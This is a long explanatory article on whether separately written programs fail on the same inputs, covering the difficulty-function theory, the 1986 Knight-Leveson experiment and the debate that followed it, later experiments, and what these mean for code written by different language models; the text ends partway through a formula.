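# Coincident bugs and vulnerabilities in code written by different language models

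## Why it matters whether separately written programs fail together

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable. Several programmers or teams each write a complete program to the same specification, without consulting one another. All the programs then run on every input, and a voting routine selects the output that most of them give. Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed the method in 1977, and engineers have since run separately written programs side by side in railway signalling and in the flight controls of Airbus aircraft. Voting corrects a mistake in one program only if most of the others are right on that input. The method's value therefore depends on how often separately written programs, or versions, fail on the same input.

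Whether separately written programs fail together was for decades a question about human programmers. It has returned because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools, can write a complete program from a specification in minutes. Developers who once needed three teams can now use three models from three companies. This offers protection only if the models make different mistakes. The relevant theory dates from the 1980s and is mostly simple arithmetic.

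### Faults and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering correct service, and a fault as the underlying cause. For a program, the fault is a mistake in its text (a bug), and the failure is a wrong output or a crash on a particular input. A program that computes an average by dividing by the number of readings contains a fault if it doesn't handle zero readings, but the fault stays dormant until someone supplies an empty list.

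Software does not wear out, and *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) attributes the randomness of its failures to the inputs it receives. A program that fails on an input will usually fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. Each program therefore has a fixed set of inputs on which it fails, and the uncertainty is whether the next input will be in that set. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means that inputs from the set occur once in a thousand uses. The same program may have a different rate with another user, who supplies different inputs.

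A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. A shared fault is the same mistake of reasoning or coding in two or more versions. Shared faults are an obvious source of coincident failures, but Kim, Vouk and McAllister point out in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* that different faults can also cause them. For example, if one version mishandles empty lists and another mishandles any list with fewer than two entries, both fail on an empty list. Kim and colleagues also single out the case in which the versions return the same wrong answer. If two of three versions return different wrong answers, all three outputs disagree and the system can at least raise an alarm, but if the two return the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. This always happens when two versions are wrong about a yes-or-no output, because only one wrong answer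 is possible.

Security flaws fit the vocabulary a little awkwardly. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as a fault inside a system that lets something outside do harm. A program can contain one and still return the right output on every ordinary input, so comparing those outputs won't reveal it. An attacker also chooses the input, so a weakness that random use would trigger once in a million runs can be the only part of the program an attacker ever uses. If several versions have the same weakness, one attack may work on all of them.

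### What independence would buy

Running identical copies of a program on several computers guards against a broken computer but does little against a bug, since every copy contains it. One remedy is to run separately written versions instead. Engineers hoped, as they had with hardware, that these versions would fail independently, so that one version's failure on an input would make another's failure on that input no more or less likely.

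Suppose that three versions each fail with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The sum is

3p² − 2p³.

Suppose three programs each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent. Any two of them would fail together with probability p², which is once in a million inputs if p is 1 in 1,000. This is the independence baseline, against which actual coincident failures can be compared. A system that takes the majority vote of the three would fail on about 3 inputs in a million, so three mediocre programs would make a system more than 300 times as reliable as any one of them. (This calculation treats any two failures as a lost vote, even if the two wrong outputs differ.)

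Independence would also save a great deal of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 inputs without a failure before a tester can be 99% confident that it fails on at most 1 input in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000 the number is 46,000, and at that rate 1 in a million takes about 4.6 million. Suppose instead that any one of three versions can shut down a plant, so that the safety system fails only if all three do. Salako and Strigini (2013) observe in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that if the versions fail independently, showing that each fails at most 1 time in 100 is enough to show that the system fails at most 1 time in a million. That takes fewer than 500 failure-free tests per version.

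By the mid-1980s engineers had begun to rely on the assumption that separately written programs rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* gives several examples. Pairs of programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some researchers proposed testing versions against each other without working out the right answers, because they thought two programs would hardly ever share a fault. One suggestion was to buy versions from hobbyists by mail order. Knight and Leveson suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary conditions, even when they work alone. Their 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program supported this suspicion.

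### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), from NASA's Langley Research Center, offers an explanation of why separately written programs can fail together. Eckhardt and Lee asked what follows if programmers work in perfect isolation but some inputs are harder to get right than others. They considered all the programmers who might take on a specification and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. Writing a version then amounts to picking one of these programmers at random and taking their program, and "separately written" means that the picks do not affect each other.

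For any one input, two such versions do fail independently: the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). The trouble starts when the input varies. Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the independence baseline. The second term is never negative and is zero only if θ has the same value on essentially every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, separately written versions will on average fail together more often than the baseline rate. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

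Two coins can come up tails together more often than independence predicts, even if neither influences the other. If each comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally common, then each coin gives tails half the time. Independence would put the probability of two tails at 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, because both coins respond to the same conditions.

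The gap can be far larger in software, because difficulty tends to concentrate in a small share of inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each makes a given version fail with probability 0.1, and that the other 99% never cause a failure. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, the same as before. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the next version also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

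Three versions combined by majority vote fail on a hard input with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028, and across all inputs with probability 0.00028. That failure rate is about 3.6 times lower than a single version's. If the versions failed independently, it would be more than 300 times lower. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar shortfall in a more gradual example, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. There, a majority vote among five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold under independence, and pushing the failure rate below 1 in a billion takes seventeen versions instead of five.

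Voting can even increase the chance of failure when more than half of the population gets an input wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails on it 64.8% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as more versions are added. In such cases, most of the programmers share one misconception, so a single correct program is outvoted.

This result requires only that some inputs are harder than others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) explains it by ambiguous specifications and by programmers who share training or a textbook. Those are plausible reasons why an input might be hard, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The result is also an average over all the pairs of versions that might be drawn. A particular pair may share all of its failing inputs or none, so the model cannot replace measuring the specific versions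 being used.

### When two methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew every version from a single population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for several. A manager might require one team to use a different programming language from the other, or a different way of testing. Each such method has its own difficulty function, and for one version written by method A and another by method B the probability of a coincident failure becomes

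(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, each of which causes a version written by that method to fail with probability 0.1, and the overlap between the two groups varies.

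| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail on | Compared with the independence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 inputs in a million | 100 times |
| Half | 50 inputs in a million | 50 times |
| 1 in 100, as chance would have it | 1 input in a million | Equal |
| None | No inputs | Below it |

Halving the overlap only halves the coincident failures. To reach the baseline, the hard inputs of the two methods must overlap no more than two randomly chosen groups of inputs would, which is hard to achieve when both methods address the same problem. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expected difficulty functions to be positively correlated in practice, though never identical, so a pair of programs from two equally reliable methods should fail together less often than a pair from one method, by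 an amount that has to be measured.

The condition that the methods be equally reliable matters, because pairing a method with a less reliable one can increase joint failures even when the two differ. Suppose that method B's programs fail with probability 0.2 on a tenth of all inputs, including the 1% that are hard for A. Nine-tenths of the inputs that are hard for B never cause A's programs to fail, so the methods certainly differ. Yet an A version and a B version fail together on 2 inputs in 10,000, twice as often as two A versions would.

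Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for distributing methods among three versions under a majority vote. To see why, suppose that programs written by method A always mishandle empty lists and negative numbers, those by method B negative numbers and leap years, and those by method C leap years and empty lists. Two of the three versions fail on each kind of input, so the vote fails on all three kinds. A single version would be better because it fails on only two.

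### Language models as programmers

To judge whether a different language model counts as a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense, it helps to know how a model produces code. A language model is a large neural network trained on an enormous body of text, much of it program code, to predict what comes next. It writes a program one fragment at a time, each usually a few characters long. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments and software picks one, normally with some randomness, so the same model can write two different programs from the same specification. Further training, on examples and on programming tasks that a computer can score by running tests, shifts the probabilities towards code that works.

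A language model fits the theory unusually well because, with fixed settings, it is a probability distribution over programs. The population of programs that a group of programmers might have written is imaginary, and nobody can draw from it at will. With a model, anyone who can pay for the computing can draw a thousand versions and run them all on an input, and the fraction that fail is an estimate of θ for that input. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, measured this function from over six thousand programs written to one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's theory applies to several programs from one model, and Littlewood and Miller's applies to programs from two. With two models, the overlap between their hard inputs is what matters, and we can't infer it from the names of the companies that made them.

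Ron and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Composer families, define a coding agent as a model plus a harness, the software around it. The harness lets the model open files, run the program, read error messages and revise the code, so an agent can remove many faults before anyone else sees the program. The faults most likely to survive are those its own tests do not expose. If the model has misread the specification, it may well repeat the mistake in its tests.

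Different models may make different mistakes because companies select their training data differently and train for different tasks, and one harness may require tests while another does not. But the models may also have a lot in common. Every company has access to much of the same public code, textbooks and programming forum answers, including the mistakes in them. Models can also learn from one another, either because a developer deliberately trains one on another's output (distillation) or because code written by one model ends up on public sites and then in another model's training data. Ron and colleagues list shared training material and overlapping model lineages among the factors that could confound their experiment.

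Common sources of this kind violate an assumption of both 1980s models, that the versions are developed in isolation. Salako and Strigini extended the theory to developers who share an education or a reference book, and they argue that such sharing can both help and harm. Sending every team the same correction to the specification removes a fault from all the versions, but it may also give the teams the same view of the problem. Good public code might likewise improve every language model while making their remaining failures more alike.

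The 1% of hard inputs show how bad the harmful side could get. Suppose that each hard input calls for a formula, that both writers copy it from the same source, and that the source is wrong with probability 0.1. Each version still fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average, but whenever one fails, the other does too. The joint failure rate is therefore also 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the independence baseline, and adding the second version does not improve reliability.

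## The Knight-Leveson experiment of 1986

John Knight and Nancy Leveson designed their experiment to test whether failures in separately written programs are statistically independent. Earlier experiments with N-version programming had found shared faults, but Knight and Leveson found no experiment whose design allowed a firm conclusion about independence. In two of them, the experimenters had assumed independence and counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, which would have hidden any mistake common to both. Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that students at two universities had written to the same specification, and ran them all on the same million inputs.

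### The launch interceptor problem

The students had to write a Pascal procedure that decides whether to launch a missile at an approaching object. Each input contains between 2 and 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and nineteen parameters such as a length, a radius and an area. The problem came from an aerospace company. The Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a three-version study that exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the text to remove them. (Ron and colleagues gave the same problem to coding agents in 2026.)

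A program first works out whether each of fifteen "launch interceptor conditions" holds. Most are small geometry problems. Condition 1 holds if two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length, and condition 2 holds if three consecutive points don't fit in a circle of a given radius. Condition 3 holds if three consecutive points form an angle at the middle point that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount. Several later conditions apply the same tests to points separated by a set number of other points, and the last three each combine two such tests.

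The program then combines the conditions using a 15-by-15 table from the input, which gives a rule for each pair: both must hold, at least one must hold, or the pair doesn't matter. It stores the results in a second table of the same size. Other inputs determine which conditions count for this launch. The program gives the launch signal only if all the entries in those conditions' rows of the second table are true.

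For each input, Knight and Leveson checked 241 true-or-false values: the 225 entries of the second table, the fifteen conditions, and the launch decision. They recorded a failure if any value was wrong or if the program crashed. This is a strict standard, since the launch decision is the only real output, and a program could get an intermediate result wrong and still make the right decision.

### Writing and testing the versions

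Nine of the programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. The programmers were graduate students and final-year undergraduates, and most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any reference book, as competing companies might. Students emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. On average, each student spent about 16 hours designing and coding and 27 hours debugging and testing.

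Rounding had caused problems in the earlier three-version study. Two programs could calculate the same quantity in different orders, get slightly different results and appear to disagree. Knight and Leveson therefore supplied a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, and instructed the students to use it for every comparison of real numbers.

Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers. Once a program worked on these and on the student's own tests, it had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated inputs, with a different set for each version. If every version had faced the same set, any widespread fault those inputs exposed would have been removed from all of them, and Knight and Leveson would have underestimated how many faults the versions shared.

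Knight and Leveson judged the outputs against those of a twenty-eighth program, which they called the gold program. The Research Triangle Institute had written it in FORTRAN and run it on several million test cases, and Knight and Leveson had it translated into Pascal and reviewed line by line. A fault shared by the gold program and all 27 versions would have gone undetected, but detecting it would only have added to the coincident failures. A fault in the gold program alone would have made every correct version appear to fail at once, which never happened.

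Fifteen computers processed the million random inputs, on and off, from May to September 1984. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar screen. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of use.

### How often the versions failed together

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs.

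Knight and Leveson compared this count with the independence baseline, which they calculated as follows. Let p1, p2, …, pN be the failure rates of the N versions. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pN).

For the probability that version 1 fails and all the others succeed, replace the factor (1 − p1) with p1, which gives P0 × p1/(1 − p1). Adding up the same expression for every version gives the probability that exactly one fails:

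P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + pN/(1 − pN)].

In all other cases at least two versions fail, so

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

With the 27 measured failure rates, P0 is about 0.98117 and P1 about 0.01871, which leaves roughly 0.00013 for Pmore.

Over n inputs, the number K of coincident failures would then follow a binomial distribution, with mean nPmore and standard deviation √(nPmore(1 − Pmore)). Knight and Leveson measured how many standard deviations separated the actual count from this mean:

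z = (K − nPmore)/√(nPmore(1 − Pmore)).

For n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,255, Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51. This implies that nPmore, the mean under independence, is about 126. (The published failure counts give 127, a negligible difference.) The standard deviation is then √126, or about 11.2, so K is 1,129, or about 100 standard deviations, above the mean. Under independence, z would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred, so they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

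The z value is so large partly because there were so many tests. With 10,000 inputs and the same failure rates, it would have been about 10. The ratio of the two counts is a better measure of the effect. There were ten times as many coincident failures as there would be if the versions failed independently, and the excess is far greater for larger groups of versions. The right-hand column of the table below is calculated from the same 27 failure rates.

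| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs in the experiment | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | practically 0 |
| 6 | 32 | practically 0 |
| 7 | 12 | practically 0 |
| 8 | 2 | practically 0 |

If the versions had failed independently, three or more should have failed together on less than one input in the whole experiment, but they did so on 704. This pattern would arise if some inputs were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

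Many of the coincident failures involved versions from both universities, so they can't all be explained by students picking up the same bad habits from the same teachers. Irvine's version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which Virginia's version 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. Irvine's versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 inputs on which Virginia's version 7 failed. Other pairs shared no failures. For example, Irvine's version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a version from Virginia.

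Majority voting would still have improved reliability. At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any input, so a vote among all of them would have been right on every input. Few projects could pay for 27 versions, so the result for three is more relevant. The counts in the table imply that, averaged over all 2,925 possible triples, at least two of the three versions failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 702 for the average single version. A triple was about nineteen times as reliable as one version, but would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the versions had failed independently. Some gain is consistent with the view of Littlewood and colleagues that the wider evidence clearly shows several different versions can be expected to do better than one.

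### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, all of which remained after the students' own testing and the 200-case acceptance test. The number of faults in a program was a poor predictor of its reliability. Version 26 contained seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 contained three and failed more than ten times as often.

Many of the bugs were ordinary slips. One student forgot to set a function's return value on one path through it, so the function returned whatever was in that part of memory. This caused 607 failures. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j], which passed the wrong coordinate to a function and caused 1,297 failures.

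The faults that several students shared were more obscure. Four versions compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because the cosine falls steadily as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees. Near 180 degrees, however, the cosine hardly changes. For example, angles of 3.1410 and 3.1415 radians, both just under 180 degrees, differ in the fifth digit, so the comparison function, which works to six digits, correctly treats one as smaller. Their cosines, −0.99999982 and −0.999999996, are equal to six digits. As a result, the four versions gave wrong answers in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each. This fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared fault need not cause many coincident failures.

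Another shared fault concerned points on a straight line. A program can detect whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle they form at one of them. If that point lies between the other two, the angle is 180 degrees. If it lies at one end, the angle is zero. More than one student allowed for only one of these cases. Because the surrounding algorithms differed, the fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, but the first version failed every time the second did.

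About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson attributed all of these shared faults to gaps in the students' grasp of geometry or numerical analysis, rather than to the specification. They offered two possible explanations for the high proportion. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students' questionnaire answers support this, since the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so that misconceptions account for more of the remaining faults.

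In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind each version's failures in more detail. They confirmed that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but also found errors that seemed different yet led to correlated failures. They attributed these failures to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in various parts of the solution, and gave a formal model of the effect. They therefore thought that minor changes in how people develop the software would do little to reduce coincident failures. A later NASA paper by Prokop quotes them as counting a change of programming language among these minor changes.

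A made-up example shows how different errors can coincide. Suppose that three radar points lie exactly on a line and that a program must decide whether a given circle can contain them, as condition 2 requires. One student's program finds the radius of the circle through all three points with a formula that divides by the area of their triangle, and the calculation breaks down because the area is zero. Another student's program avoids this formula for points on a line, but it recognises them only when they form a 180-degree angle, not a zero-degree one. The mistakes have different locations and causes, yet both programs fail whenever the angle is zero. Knight and Leveson later wrote that such faults had puzzled them until they compared what each program computed for the input, instead of comparing the faulty statements. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker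 and Caglayan, 1991) examined twenty programs from a NASA experiment and also found coincident failures from both related and unrelated errors.

Special cases of this kind can cover a very small range of inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes work with Paul Ammann that mapped the inputs on which particular faults in these programs cause failure. They varied two coordinates and held everything else fixed. They used steps of 0.2 to map the region for one fault, but needed steps of a millionth for another. At this resolution the regions were solid, meaning that every input they tried inside one made the program fail. A test that only comes close to such a region doesn't reveal the fault, which helps explain how faults went undetected in 200 random tests but caused failures in a million tests.

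### The dispute with Avižienis and his former students

The results provoked a long argument. Nearly all the criticism came from Avižienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn.

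Some of the objections were about the programmers. Avižienis pointed out that each program was one student's coursework, whereas UCLA had paid teams of two to work full time for twelve weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA programmers were students too, and that they couldn't see why pay or the time of year would make people less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They thought students' errors might well be more random than those of professionals. In their own experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures correlated with those in the program of a student with no such experience. This is weak evidence either way because it involves only one pair of programmers. Knight and Leveson agreed that the lack of professionals was a real limitation of all these experiments.

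Avižienis and Joseph also argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming, because Knight and Leveson had imposed no development standards and had not documented how they kept the programmers apart. According to Avižienis, a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avižienis's own published definition, which called for writing the versions independently. Their paper did describe the rules for isolation and communication, which were the same as UCLA's. As an added safeguard, some of the programmers were strangers 3,000 miles apart. They also denied that a casual process had produced poor programs, pointing out that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Knight and Leveson said that only a controlled comparison on the same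 problem could show whether a stricter process would have reduced the coincident failures, and nobody had made one.

Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for such software, but said that he had misunderstood what the tests were for. The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 inputs only checked that each version was fit to enter the experiment. The million random inputs simulated use, based on a pattern that people at Boeing considered realistic. In response to the idea that more testing would have eliminated the shared faults, they cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggested that people who write tests are likely to overlook the same special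 cases that programmers do.

The most substantial disagreement was over identical faults. Avižienis and Lyu reported that a UCLA experiment with six versions had produced only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and one more pair among the five found by later tests. They took this as a major disagreement with the 1986 results. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system compares outputs, so what matters is how often versions fail together, and the UCLA researchers had neither published failure rates nor tested for independence. Different faults can also cause coincident failures, as they had in the 27 programs. This reply is convincing because a count of identical faults can't establish that failures are independent. Kelly himself was in the group that later ran the statistical test on twenty NASA programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

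Avižienis and Lyu objected that the problem, whose specification was 6 pages long compared with 64 at UCLA, was too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson considered both problems small by industrial standards. They said their specification was short because they had deliberately left out advice on algorithms, which gave the students more freedom to differ. The UCLA specification specified many of the algorithms and required programs to produce certain intermediate values in a fixed order. Knight and Leveson thought this made the UCLA programs nearly identical in design, and that comparing them would therefore reveal few identical faults.

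Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if the versions gave different wrong answers. He thought only similar wrong answers should count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system meant to keep working has failed if it produces no result, and that by Joseph's definition any program could become perfectly reliable by always stopping before it gave an answer. Two versions might also have gone wrong on different bits of the 241-bit output, in which case a separate vote on each bit could have corrected both. In a later thesis, A. J. Margosis repeated the voting bit by bit and got results identical to those Knight and Leveson had published.

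### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption that versions fail independently does not hold for this problem. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs and asked for more experiments. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines by the 1986 paper's count, so the experiment could not reveal faults in the connections between the parts of a large system. Knight and Leveson still thought the size was realistic, because few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions.

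Knight and Leveson explicitly denied having shown that N-version programming does not work. A system of several versions may be less reliable than if its versions failed independently and still be reliable enough, perhaps with more versions. They recommended Eckhardt and Lee's model for predicting how many versions are needed. But they advised against using the method in crucial systems until more evidence was available. The journal version, as they quote it in their reply, limits this advice to systems whose reliability engineers have calculated by assuming independence.

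Knight and Leveson were more sceptical about the highest levels of safety. US aviation rules require failures of critical aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion hours of operation. By 1990, they wrote, no one had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this, and it would not be their first choice for making software safer. They also noted that, apart from Shimeall and Leveson, none of the university experimenters had investigated whether the money for extra versions would be better spent on testing or formal verification.

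## Other experiments with human programmers

Other groups ran similar experiments on tasks ranging from shutting down a reactor to landing an aircraft, and their results show how typical the 1986 findings were. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares nine experiments, including the 1986 one. All nine followed the same basic plan, although some researchers compared the programs with one another instead of with a trusted program.

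### Reactors, accelerometers and landings

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS), which Bishop worked on, was small but used experienced programmers and good quality control. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor, using two specifications and two programming languages between them. When the researchers ran the three programs against each other, all the faults they found came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, and none from design mistakes. Five of the faults affected a single version, and two affected two versions.

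NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a much larger experiment in 1985, in which sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of a program. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) analysed these versions in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight accelerometers, mounted on the four triangular faces of a half-octahedron, and must keep working when some of them break. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that graduate students working in pairs had ten weeks to write each version in Pascal. The programs then went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before the final trial on more than 900,000 inputs.

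At UCLA, Avižienis's group had six teams write an automatic aircraft landing program, each in a different language. The group used a stricter procedure than earlier experimenters had. The specification set the points at which the running programs would compare intermediate results, and a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. Researchers at the University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell then refined this procedure in another flight-control experiment with fifteen versions, twelve of which appear in Bishop's fault counts.

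### Mistakes that several teams made

Bishop counted the faults that were identical or very similar in different versions, and noted how many versions the most widespread one affected.

| Experiment | Versions | Similar faults | Most versions with the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27-version experiment | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| NASA | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| UCLA | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Iowa and Rockwell | 12 | 2 | 2 |

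The 1986 programs were not unusual. NASA's had nearly as many similar faults, one of which affected a quarter of the versions. The two flight-control experiments had better results, which Bishop attributes partly to their procedure, but they also had fewer programs. Six versions form only 15 pairs that could share a mistake, while 27 versions form 351.

One of the NASA mistakes shows how the same misunderstanding can cause different failures. The program looks for broken sensors by comparing the four faces in pairs, for a total of six comparisons. If all three comparisons that involve one face fail, that face is probably faulty. Walker and Caglayan found five programs that mishandled inputs on which four comparisons failed, generally because the programmers had assumed this could never happen. One program reported that the whole system had broken down, and another reported no fault. A third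 went wrong in only 3 of the 15 ways in which four of the six comparisons can fail.

Some of the mistakes recurred in 2002, when 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the NASA program again, in C and from a corrected specification. The program must cut each sensor reading to 12 bits. Cai and colleagues report that eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot this step. (Certification testing exposed the fault in the NASA programs, which is presumably why Bishop's largest figure for them is five.) In both experiments, the most common shared mistakes were in the display module, one of the simplest parts of the program. Thirteen Hong Kong versions had the same display error. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid the module less attention because it was easy, so the inputs that make many programs fail may not look difficult.

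In most of the early experiments, the specification was the main source of shared faults. If it leaves something out, every team has to guess, and several may guess the same way. Testing increases the proportion of such faults, because it removes ordinary coding mistakes sooner. In a three-version experiment at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. An incorrect acceptance test can also let a shared fault survive. A follow-up to PODS found one such fault, common to the programs that the researchers had considered perfect.

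Better specifications helped. NASA's teams asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the Iowa and Rockwell experiment, where no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. At UCLA, illegible text caused one of the two shared specification faults, and a team's failure to act on a correction caused the other. More formal notations also reduced gaps and ambiguities. Bishop was less convinced by giving each team a different specification, since the specifications might not describe the same program. The 27-version experiment had also shown that a clear specification does not prevent every shared fault.

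Bishop found little connection between the programming language and either the number of shared faults or a program's performance after acceptance testing. Programmers did make fewer mistakes in highly structured languages such as Ada and Modula-2, which check how a program uses each kind of data, and the most in assembler, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The Hong Kong students, writing in C, forgot to set the initial values of variables, as the NASA students had in Pascal.

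### How much voting helped

Published figures for the NASA experiment differ widely. Bishop reports that the average triple reduced the failure rate of a single version by a factor of only four. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson list average failure rates of 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 for triples, a thirtyfold reduction.

Much of the difference depends on what "average triple" means. Walker and Caglayan list how many of the 920,746 inputs caused failures in no versions, one version, two versions and so on. These counts give an average failure rate of 0.0053 for a single version, but two ways of calculating the rate for triples give very different results.

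| Source of the triple's failure rate | Failure rate | Gain over one version |
|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Lee's formula, applied to the counts | 0.0011 | 4.7 times |
| Average over the 1,140 triples that the 20 versions can form | 0.0004 | 13 times |
| Knight and Leveson's reply | 0.0002 | 30 times |

Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats the twenty programs as a sample from a much larger population. If one of the twenty fails on an input, the formula takes 5% as the failure rate on that input across the whole population. The probability that at least two programs in a new triple would fail on it is then 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³, or about 0.7%. In a triple drawn from the actual twenty, at most one program fails on that input, and the other two outvote it. Inputs on which exactly one program failed therefore account for 38% of the triple failures that the formula predicts, but for none in the average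 over actual triples. The formula is suited to estimating how three newly commissioned programs would perform, and the average over actual triples to estimating how three programs chosen at random from these twenty would perform.

Bishop's fourfold gain is close to the formula's result. Neither method gives 0.0002. Knight and Leveson took that figure from a 1989 account that preceded the experiment's main paper. The thirtyfold gain therefore deserves less weight than the other two figures.

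Averages describe these programs poorly because two of them caused about 97% of all the failures. Those two failed together on more than 20,000 inputs. Of the 1,140 triples, the 18 that contain both account for more than four-fifths of the failures across all triples. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of triples never failed, depending on the operating mode, while one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

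The Iowa and Rockwell programs benefited more from voting. After their first acceptance test, the average triple was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or 58 times if the voting system also corrected errors in the versions as they ran. After a second acceptance test, eleven of the twelve versions had no known faults, so every possible triple was right every time, but few errors were left for voting to correct.

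### Why unrelated faults surface together

A follow-up to PODS measured coincident failures one pair of faults at a time. Bishop and his colleagues took early versions of the programs, which still contained many faults, and modified them so that they could switch each fault on or off. For each pair of faults they calculated a dependency factor,

D = Pab/(Pa·Pb),

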